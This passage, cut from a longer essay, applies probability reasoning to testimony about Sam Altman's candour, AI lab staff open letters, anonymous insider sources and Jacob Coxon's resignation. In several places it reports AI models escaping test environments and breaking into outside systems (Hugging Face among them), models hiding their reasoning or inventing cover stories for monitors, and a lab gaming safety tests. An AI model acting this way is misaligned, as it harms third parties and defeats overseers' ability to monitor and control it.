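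chance of hearing the charges if they are true = 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9

chance of hearing them if they are false = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The likelihood ratio is 9, which takes a reader from even odds to 90%. It stays at 9 whether the source makes three charges or thirty, because whatever makes her wrong about the first, such as a habit of mistaking vagueness for deceit, would probably make her wrong about the rest.

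This depends on Murati's errors occurring together. If an unreliable Murati tossed a separate coin for each charge, five charges would be worth 129 to 1, since she would rarely make all five by chance. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases, but a grudge or a misunderstanding of someone's character is much more like one error that affects every charge than a series of coin tosses.

A second source with the same reliability, whose errors have nothing to do with Murati's, would multiply the ratio by 9 again, to 81. A reader who began at even odds would then be at almost 99%. The second source would make more difference to a sceptic who began at 10%, raising their estimate from 50% with Murati's testimony alone to 90% with both.

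Sutskever was not a second source for the charges he took from Murati. If he would have believed whatever she told him, his agreement adds nothing and the ratio stays at 9. If he was equally likely to be following her or judging for himself, the ratio for the two together is about 16. Even a 10% chance that he was following her lowers the ratio to about 43, from the 81 it would be if he was certainly judging for himself. His long-standing wish to remove Altman may have made him less critical of her material, though it also suggests that he had reasons of his own.

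This limit applies less to screenshots. A genuine screenshot records what somebody wrote, whether or not Murati is a good judge of character. But she chose which messages to pass on. A determined colleague could probably find a few dozen awkward messages from almost any chief executive, so a reader would also need to see the surrounding messages.

### Why courts distrust hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. If Sutskever tells a jury that Murati told him Altman had lied, the jurors have to rely on Murati's word without hearing from her. She was not under oath when she said it, and nobody can ask her how she knows.

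Every retelling adds a chance of error. The Y Combinator charge went from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the directors. If Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever are each reliable with probability 0.8, the chance that all three are is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the report is no better than a coin toss when any of them is unreliable, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 for one person to about 3 for three. This also assumes that Lightcap knew why Altman had left.

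Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, applied the rule against both sides. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal because no witness had written it. Musk's lawyers also could not use the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted the article. They could use Toner's answers about an article she and McCauley had written for The Economist, since Toner could answer for her own words. The judge also excluded a letter in which Delaware's attorney general raised no objection to OpenAI's restructuring, partly because Musk's lawyers would not be able to cross-examine anyone from that office. Swift (2026) reported that during the trial the judge said she would strike testimony about Musk's bid to buy OpenAI from his financial manager, Jared Birchall, who had no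 personal knowledge of the bid.

Newspaper readers get nearly all their testimony second-hand, and coverage of this trial contains small examples of what can go wrong. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began questioning Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), but "I think so" according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That difference is harmless, but a worse one concerns Murati's phrase "creating chaos", which refers to Altman in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) and to Musk in Bloomberg's article. One of these reports must be wrong or badly incomplete.

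Murati gave her deposition under threat of perjury, as Futurism noted, which made lying riskier for her. If half of the 10% chance of a false report from her comes from lying and half from honest error, an oath that prevented every lie would cut the chance to 5% and raise the ratio from 9 to 18. The other 5% would remain, because an oath does not prevent honest mistakes.

Cross-examination can uncover mistakes as well as lies, because the other side's lawyer can ask what the witness saw and what she only heard about. In Sutskever's deposition, for example, Eddy showed that he had no direct access to several of the events he had described, which a director could easily have missed on reading the memo. She did not show that he had lied about anything.

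Courts exclude a lot of hearsay because they worry that jurors will give it too much weight. Outsiders can instead give a second-hand report less weight, then increase it if the original speaker comes forward.

### What witnesses confirmed at first hand

Several of the original speakers testified at the trial in Oakland in May 2026. Molo listed four people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. If the four were independent sources and each multiplied the odds by 9, together they would multiply the odds by 6,561. The true figure is far lower because some of them had relied on one another.

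In her most specific testimony, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal review group. She then checked with Kwon and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

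The same charge is in Sutskever's memo. Jurors could now hear it from Murati, who had spoken to both Altman and Kwon, and her testimony is much better evidence than Sutskever's version. But the memo and the testimony count as one source, because both rely on Murati. Testimony from Kwon, or an email in which he gave his opinion, would be a second source. Altman may also have misunderstood Kwon, or repeated something Kwon had said before looking into the matter properly.

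More generally, Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, so she is less likely to have invented her complaints to get rid of him. But Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Both accounts can be true if she wanted someone to restrain Altman and then became alarmed at what his dismissal was doing to the company. Still, two people who talk about their boss for months may well come to interpret him similarly. If both call him a liar, that is weaker evidence than if both separately remember the same false statement.

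Some of Sutskever's grounds for distrust did not come from Murati's screenshots. In 2017, during negotiations over OpenAI's structure, he and Brockman wrote to Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgments, and asked whether advanced AI was "truly your primary motivation". They did not accuse Altman of lying, and Brockman later became one of Altman's closest allies. Still, the message shows that Sutskever doubted Altman's motives six years before the memo.

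Sutskever had financial interests on both sides in 2026. He ran a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but he also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Testimony that damaged Altman could have cost him a lot of money, which is a reason to believe it. That reason is weaker than it looks, because he was answering lawyers' questions in a lawsuit rather than volunteering to speak, and he had already sworn to much of the testimony and could hardly take it back.

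Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. She also said that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her overall judgment therefore depended partly on him and, through him, on Murati.

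Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced extreme concern that the company released it without telling them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she had reasons to help his case. But she agreed with Toner about something that every director at the time would have known. This is probably the best-supported complaint of all, though failing to tell directors something is not the same as lying to them.

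McCauley's testimony mixed what she had experienced with what she had heard. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a recording that Piedmont Exedra described. She can speak to those doubts directly. She also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. An outsider would want to know who had told her about it.

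OpenAI's lawyers suggested another reason the directors might have turned against Altman. Under Eddy's questioning, Sutskever recalled that Toner had published an article in October 2023 praising Anthropic, and that he had once supported removing her from the board. He also described a call on the weekend after the dismissal about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all. Sutskever was on the call, so his account is first-hand, and it suggests that some directors were open to a different future for OpenAI. But they could have turned to Anthropic simply because they had just dismissed their chief executive and the company was falling apart.

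Altman disagreed with all four witnesses. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told Molo. When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." He would not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Like his denial about the exit agreements, these answers are hardly evidence either way.

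Molo got further by asking about a public statement. Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In court he confirmed that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Anyone can compare those two statements without trusting Murati, Sutskever or the directors. Whether it is fairer to call the Senate statement false or incomplete depends partly on how large the interest was.

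The testimony as a whole makes it very likely that Altman repeatedly told colleagues things that were inconsistent or left out something important. Murati, Sutskever and Toner each described this from their own experience. Those experiences were largely separate, but I would still count the three as roughly two independent sources. It is harder to say whether he meant to deceive people, because a manager who hates conflict and tells everyone what they want to hear would contradict himself in the same way. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the errors usually helped him, since honest mistakes should sometimes hurt him. The memo is weak evidence for this test because a memo of complaints is unlikely to include the mistakes that hurt him.

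### The New Yorker investigation

A month before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, after working on it for a year and a half. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people, seen previously undisclosed internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague.

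A hundred interviews amount to fewer than a hundred independent sources, because many of the people reporters approach about a well-known event will have read the same coverage or heard the story from the same colleagues. A reader would learn more from knowing how many of the hundred had personally caught Altman in a false statement, and how many had worked closely with him and never had.

The investigation did use material from outside Murati's circle. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever and by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so notes he made as an employee cannot have come from the 2023 screenshots. He now runs OpenAI's main competitor, but he did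 not when he wrote them. That makes him a better candidate than Sutskever for a second independent source, at least for the earlier years.

Amodei was hardly neutral even then. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Someone involved in that dispute could easily have taken Altman's evasiveness for dishonesty. Molo tried to raise the New Yorker article in court, but the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

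### OpenAI's reply and the WilmerHale review

OpenAI's main answer to the charges is a review of the dismissal that WilmerHale, a law firm hired by a committee of the new board, finished in March 2024. OpenAI wrote that the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, far more than Sutskever or the old board had looked at. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They found that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

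The lawyers also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's deposition supports this. He called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and did not recall any discussion with the other directors about questioning the people he had named. He had wanted Altman gone, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the board's failings.

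OpenAI's summary gives an outsider very little evidence about Altman's honesty. A "breakdown in trust" can happen because a chief executive lies or because his directors wrongly suspect him. The lawyers concluded that the old board's public statement, which called Altman "not consistently candid", accurately described its reasons. This means the directors believed what they said about him, but it doesn't establish whether they were right.

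OpenAI published only this summary and kept the report private, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). If the lawyers had found that Altman was truthful with the board, OpenAI would have had an excellent reason to announce it. Suppose there was an 80% chance it would have done so. The lack of an announcement then favours, by 5 to 1, the view that they did not clear him on this point. It is much weaker evidence that he lied, because the lawyers may have reached no conclusion about whether he was truthful. Toner and McCauley said in reply that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

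The jurors could not weigh the review because Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had investigated it independently. She did not want OpenAI to strengthen its position with an investigation that would need its own trial to examine. Outsiders can give the review some weight, but the new board chose the lawyers and decided what to publish.

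### A verdict about a deadline

Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). The jurors did not have to decide whether they believed Altman about his dealings with the board, because on 18 May 2026, after two hours of discussion, all nine found that Musk had sued too late (Sharon Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims.

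The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the filing deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The result mattered greatly to OpenAI, but it should not change anyone's opinion of Altman's honesty, because jurors could have given the same answers whether they thought him a habitual liar or scrupulously truthful.

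## Staff letters and what many signatures show

The jurors never had to say what they thought of Altman, but OpenAI's employees seemed to give their opinion of him in November 2023. Days after the board dismissed him for a lack of candour, nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. An outsider who hesitates to rely on Sutskever's memo because so much of it came from one person may find hundreds of signatures more convincing.

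AI lab staff have since signed other open letters. In June 2024 a small group of current and former employees, some unnamed, asked AI companies for "a right to warn" the public about risks. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing labs asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

| Letter | Who signed | Share of staff | What signing cost | What signers could gain |
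|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, to OpenAI's board | 747 OpenAI employees | 97% | Little, since Microsoft had offered them jobs | Altman's return and a large share sale |
| June 2024, "right to warn" | 13 current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI | Under 1% | Possible retaliation, for those still employed | Protection for critics |
| July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,100 staff of several labs | About 4% at the three with the most signers | Very little, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | A way to slow down without losing to rivals |

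### The letter that brought Altman back

The number of signatures grew over a single Monday. Gulf News reported that as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, and The Decoder (2023) reported about 650, then 730. By the end of the day 747 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The signers threatened to move to Microsoft "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). That assurance made the threat believable, but it also meant that nobody who signed was risking unemployment.

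Staff also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was in the last stages of a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, reported that the sale was now in doubt. Fortune (2023) considered it "as good as dead" without Altman. The sale resumed after he returned, and investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If the 770 employees had sold $1 billion of stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million, but holdings varied a great deal and other investors could sell too.

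Even if the signers were sincere, they had good reasons to want Altman back whether or not he had been honest with the board, and few of them had seen his dealings with it. They complained in the letter that the board had not clearly explained itself. The letter is therefore almost no evidence either way about his candour with the board, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is better evidence about how he treated ordinary staff, since 97% support would have been harder to get if he had bullied most of them.

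Sutskever signed too, only weeks after sending the directors his memo. He said publicly at the time that he regretted his part in the dismissal. At the 2026 trial he testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Murati also signed, which means that two of the people with the strongest grounds for calling Altman dishonest demanded his return. By then the choice was between Altman and a probable collapse, so outsiders shouldn't read their signatures as judgments of his character.

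### When the first few signatures carry most of the information

Treating signatures as votes assumes that people made up their minds separately. In an information cascade, people copy what others have done instead of relying on their own judgment. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that this can be rational, because the choices of many people look like better evidence than one's own impression.

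Suppose every employee of a company starts out thinking it equally likely that dismissing the boss was or wasn't a mistake. Each then forms a private impression that has a 70% chance of being right. They decide one at a time whether to sign a letter calling the dismissal a mistake, and everyone can see what the people before them decided.

Ann decides first and signs, so everyone learns that she thinks the dismissal was a mistake. Her signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3.

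Ben goes next. If he disagreed with Ann, their impressions would cancel out, and we assume he would then trust his own and decline to sign. He signs, so he must agree with her. The odds are now 2.3 × 2.3, or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%.

Cara privately thinks the board was right. But when she weighs her own impression against Ann's and Ben's, the odds are still 2.3 to 1 that the board made a mistake, so she signs. She would also have signed if she had agreed with Ann and Ben, so nobody learns anything from her signature. Dan knows this, so he is in the same position as Cara was, and so is everybody after him.

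An outsider should be 84% confident that the letter is right after two signatures, and no more confident after 747. If ten people had signed without seeing each other's choices, the odds that it was right would have been about 4,800 to 1. If the board was right to dismiss the boss, there is a 9% chance that Ann and Ben both get it wrong and everyone follows them. If they disagree, the odds return to even and the next person is in Ann's position. Including these restarts, the chance that the company ends up signing a mistaken letter almost unanimously is about 16%.

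Real employees don't follow such a strict rule. Some ignore the crowd, so later signatures usually carry a little information. OpenAI's staff could also talk to one another, and may have spread real knowledge about what had happened as well as rumours. Some early names would have counted for far more than others. Sutskever's was on the letter while the total was still in the hundreds, and anyone who saw that a director had turned against his own decision had excellent reason to think the decision was wrong.

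The letter was also a threat to leave, and such threats work better when more people join in. Once 500 colleagues have said they will leave, there may not be much of a company left to stay at, so the next person has a reason to sign even if they learned nothing about Altman from the first 500.

A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature. Once 700 colleagues have signed, someone who hasn't either has a strong private reason or is away. A reporter who wanted to understand OpenAI that week should probably have started with the 23 people who hadn't signed.

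### Signing without agreeing

People in an information cascade come to believe what they sign, or at least think it likely. By contrast, people engaged in what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), publicly express views they do not hold because they fear the consequences of being honest. One of his main examples was communist Eastern Europe, where governments that seemed to have broad support fell within months in 1989, once people saw how many others had been hiding their opposition.

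An OpenAI employee who privately sided with the board had a reason to hide it, because if Altman came back, the few people who hadn't signed would be easy to identify. Suppose 99.5% of those who wanted him back signed. If 90% of those who didn't want him back also signed, out of caution, then a total of 97% means that about 74% of the staff wanted him back. If that 90% were 95%, the same total would mean that only 44% wanted him back. Outsiders can't tell from the number of signatures which case is true, but they could have from a secret ballot. True support was probably still high, because the share sale gave most staff a sincere reason to want him back.

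In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had refused to sign the letter. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he later said the company had told him it was because he had raised security concerns with the board, and that he had faced questions about his team's "loyalty to the company". OpenAI also alleged that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. In *OpenAI #8*, the AI blogger thezvi listed the refusal first among the reasons Aschenbrenner lost his job, but warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

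This is weak evidence of pressure. The dismissal has other explanations, and because it happened in 2024, it cannot show what his colleagues feared in November 2023. It may well have affected what people were willing to sign afterwards.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the day of publication, 28 July. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later.

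The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The same blogger, thezvi, reproduced a count of signers by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. By that count, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 staff had signed (9.8%), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

These percentages are far below the 97% of 2023, but the other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. Many employees may not have seen the letter before it came out, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Preference falsification is also less of a worry than it was at OpenAI in 2023, when not signing was conspicuous, because nearly everyone in 2026 didn't sign. An ambitious employee of Anthropic might have signed to please Amodei, but if the pressure had been strong, 90% of the staff probably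 wouldn't have ignored it.

Signing carried very little risk, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signers weren't asking their employers to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Any slowdown would have to apply to all companies together, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* pointed out, so no signer was offering to let a competitor get ahead.

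Their financial interests are harder to work out than those of OpenAI's staff in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A slowdown would probably reduce the companies' growth, which gives employees with shares a reason not to ask for one. But rules on pacing might protect the leading companies from newcomers, and a warning that a company's product may soon be too powerful to control can impress investors. Outsiders can't say with much confidence which effect is larger.

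It is also unclear what the signers agreed on. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems while signers thought of human extinction. The blogger replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and was the right choice because it brought in more names. It may have helped politically, but it makes the letter less informative, because an outsider can attribute only the mildest reading of the text to all the signers.

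Even on the mildest reading, the letter is some evidence. Lab staff can see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does, and over a thousand of them were willing to say that events might get out of control. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was striking. That agreement rules out the explanation that one company was trying to harm another. But the signatures aren't a thousand independent observations, because many signers were probably reacting to the same event. A week or so earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

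The letter is very weak evidence of what the labs' leaders intend. A chief executive who would gladly slow down if his rivals did would sign it, but so would one who expected that the labs would never agree to slow down and wanted to look responsible in the meantime.

### Signing against one's own interest

Outsiders have good reason to take staff letters seriously. An employee who worries alone doesn't know how many colleagues feel the same, and has reason to fear being the only one to speak. A letter lets employees see who agrees with them and speak together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed a statement in 2026 because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A signed letter also shows what staff are willing to say together in public, which an outsider can't learn from interviews with a few of them.

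How much a signature is worth as evidence depends on whether the signer stands to gain or lose. Suppose an employee who would gain from a letter signs it 90% of the time if she believes it and 60% of the time if she doesn't, so her signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Another employee, who would lose by signing, does so 20% of the time if he believes the letter and 1% of the time if he doesn't, so his signature has a ratio of 20. It would take eight signatures like hers to outweigh his, even if all eight people had decided independently.

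Employees sometimes sign letters that could cost their companies money. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand staff of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Any signers who owned shares were arguing against a source of revenue for their own company, which makes it easy to believe they meant what they signed. The letter also shows that staff will sometimes oppose what their leaders seem to want.

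The people who asked for a right to warn in June 2024 had more to lose as individuals. They wanted companies to stop retaliating against staff who share concerns about "serious risks", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The public had learned of the company's non-disparagement terms only a few weeks earlier.

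There is little doubt that the signers were sincere, but they gave outsiders few facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, made one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said "some employees believed" that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time, according to Platformer. Even this was a report of what other people thought. The letter is decent evidence that some staff were afraid to criticise their employers, since four of them would not give their names even to ask for permission to do so. It is much weaker evidence that the employers were hiding something dangerous.

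### Unnamed sources

Some insiders ask for anonymity because they fear dismissal, others because they want to keep their influence. Gladstone AI collected lab employees' private concerns while researching a report on AI risks for the US State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, that many of these employees expected to lose their say in important decisions if they went public. If he is right, anonymity lets outsiders hear from people close enough to those decisions to describe them.

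A careful journalist can make up for part of what readers lose when a source is anonymous. She can confirm that he works where he says he does, ask to see documents, compare his account with other people's, and put it to the company. Readers then have to trust her judgment instead of his. They can't find out whether he witnessed what he describes, is about to join a competitor, or has been wrong before. He also gives them nothing like the personal assurance that Moran describes, since nobody can hold him to his word. A pseudonym is better in this respect. One of the 2026 signers appears as "roon", the name he regularly uses to post about AI, so readers can at least compare his signature with his other public statements.

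Anonymity also hides whether sources are independent. Two dozen unnamed people might work on a dozen different teams, or they might talk to each other every day. Some may also have signed an open letter or spoken to another newspaper, so a reader who adds the stories together may count them twice.

The Gladstone report shows how much information readers can lose when testimony is anonymous. It draws on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, but names neither the people it quotes nor their companies. One person with "direct knowledge" of a lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them. This is a serious and fairly specific charge, but a reader who fully believes it and assumes the lab is one of those four can, with nothing else to go on, put only a 25% chance on each. Because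 the lab is unnamed, it doesn't have to answer the charge, and the other labs can't clear themselves.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. She relied on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates", some of whom worked outside the companies.

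Some of her sources' claims deserve more trust than others. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Researchers who work with these models could observe that directly, and labs or outside testers can later publish results that confirm or refute it. People have also said similar things under their own names. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

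The claim about what "many employees" believe is harder to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 16,000 staff between them that summer, according to the LinkedIn figures. If only 1% of them held this view, that would still be 160 people, so it would not be surprising for a reporter to find two dozen sources.

Some of the sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Readers should give this fear only a little weight, because they can't tell how well any of these sources knew the executives. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Outsiders can ask how long that delay lasted and what it cost.

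## Jacob Coxon's resignation and what giving up equity proves

Jacob Coxon criticised the labs under his own name, unlike the unnamed staff who spoke to Axios in November, and he gave up money when he quit. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. He added that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the whole thread.

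Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an interview with him the next day, he had been at Anthropic for four months. Staff shares there don't begin to vest until six months, so he left without any. He still had equity in OpenAI.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar warning, had drawn about 6 million. Lichtenberg partly attributes the difference to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it. That can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so an outsider can learn nothing about whether Coxon is right from the size of his audience.

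### Four months or three years

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile. Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) correctly reported that his three years covered both companies, but Fortune's headline for her story implied that he spent them all at one, saying he had quit in alarm at what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab".

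The mistake matters most for his statement to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely he was to notice. Suppose that if Anthropic were compromising safety, someone in his job would have a 10% chance each month of finding out. The chance of seeing nothing in four months would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so his report would be only about 1.5 times as likely if Anthropic were careful as if it were not. Over three years, the chance of seeing nothing would fall to about 2%, and the same report would be about 44 times as likely if Anthropic were careful. A reader who started at even odds would end up 60% confident that Anthropic was careful in the first case and 98% confident in the second.

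His job also limited what he could see. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else trained its behavior. Anthropic's own managers can also miss things for months. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that one of the company's models broke into a real outside system during a test in January, and that Anthropic discovered this only in August, when staff were reviewing old transcripts.

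Coxon had much longer to observe OpenAI than Anthropic, so his comparison of the two companies is more useful than his view of Anthropic alone. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. His OpenAI equity gave him a financial reason to say the opposite.

### What he saw, inferred and forecast

Coxon had explained to the Wall Street Journal why he thought even the most responsible player was not acting responsibly. He found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, but thought no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He therefore objected to Anthropic taking part in the race, but somebody who read only the thread could easily have thought he had caught the company doing something specific.

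His other statements also need sorting by how he could have known them.

| What Coxon said | Basis | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Observation, over four months | Testimony from staff with longer or closer access |
| Senior people express more fear in private than in public | Observation | Other staff, leaked messages, court exhibits |
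| Models know when people are testing them | Observation | Published test results |
| Many at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake | Inference from colleagues' behaviour | Hard to check |
| Anthropic's leaders race because they think nobody else will act responsibly | Inference about motives | What the leaders do when slowing down would cost them |
| Competition will force labs to skip safety steps | Forecast | Later conduct |
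| AI might cause human extinction | Forecast | Only the steps leading up to it |

In the most famous sentence of his thread, Coxon reported that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presents this as his own prediction. Coxon does share his colleagues' fear, but an outsider can accept that AI researchers are frightened without accepting that their fear is justified.

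A week later, Coxon said more about motives in a question-and-answer session on X. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story, he said Anthropic's leaders had largely started the latest race towards self-improving AI because they thought it was inevitable and were too suspicious of the American and Chinese governments to believe that negotiation could work. Around then, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN that the wrong people would end up controlling the technology if Anthropic moved too slowly, which fits Coxon's account. But a leader who mostly wanted to win would give staff the same explanation, so Coxon's testimony is better evidence of what the leaders say than of their actual motives.

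Coxon's forecast about competition doesn't require inside access. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios. It's reasonable to expect this of companies in general, and anyone who has followed another industry could have said it.

Forlini complained that Coxon gave no documents or specific examples that regulators could act on. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed nothing about either company's practices that wasn't already public. Coxon would probably agree with much of this, since he rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. Some of what alarmed him was also public, such as the Hugging Face break-in and a late August report by METR, the testing organisation, which showed that the break-in was worse than people had thought. His alarm adds little for a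 reader who already knew about these.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Coxon's posts cost him nothing to write, but leaving when he did cost him shares. Economists treat these as very different kinds of evidence.

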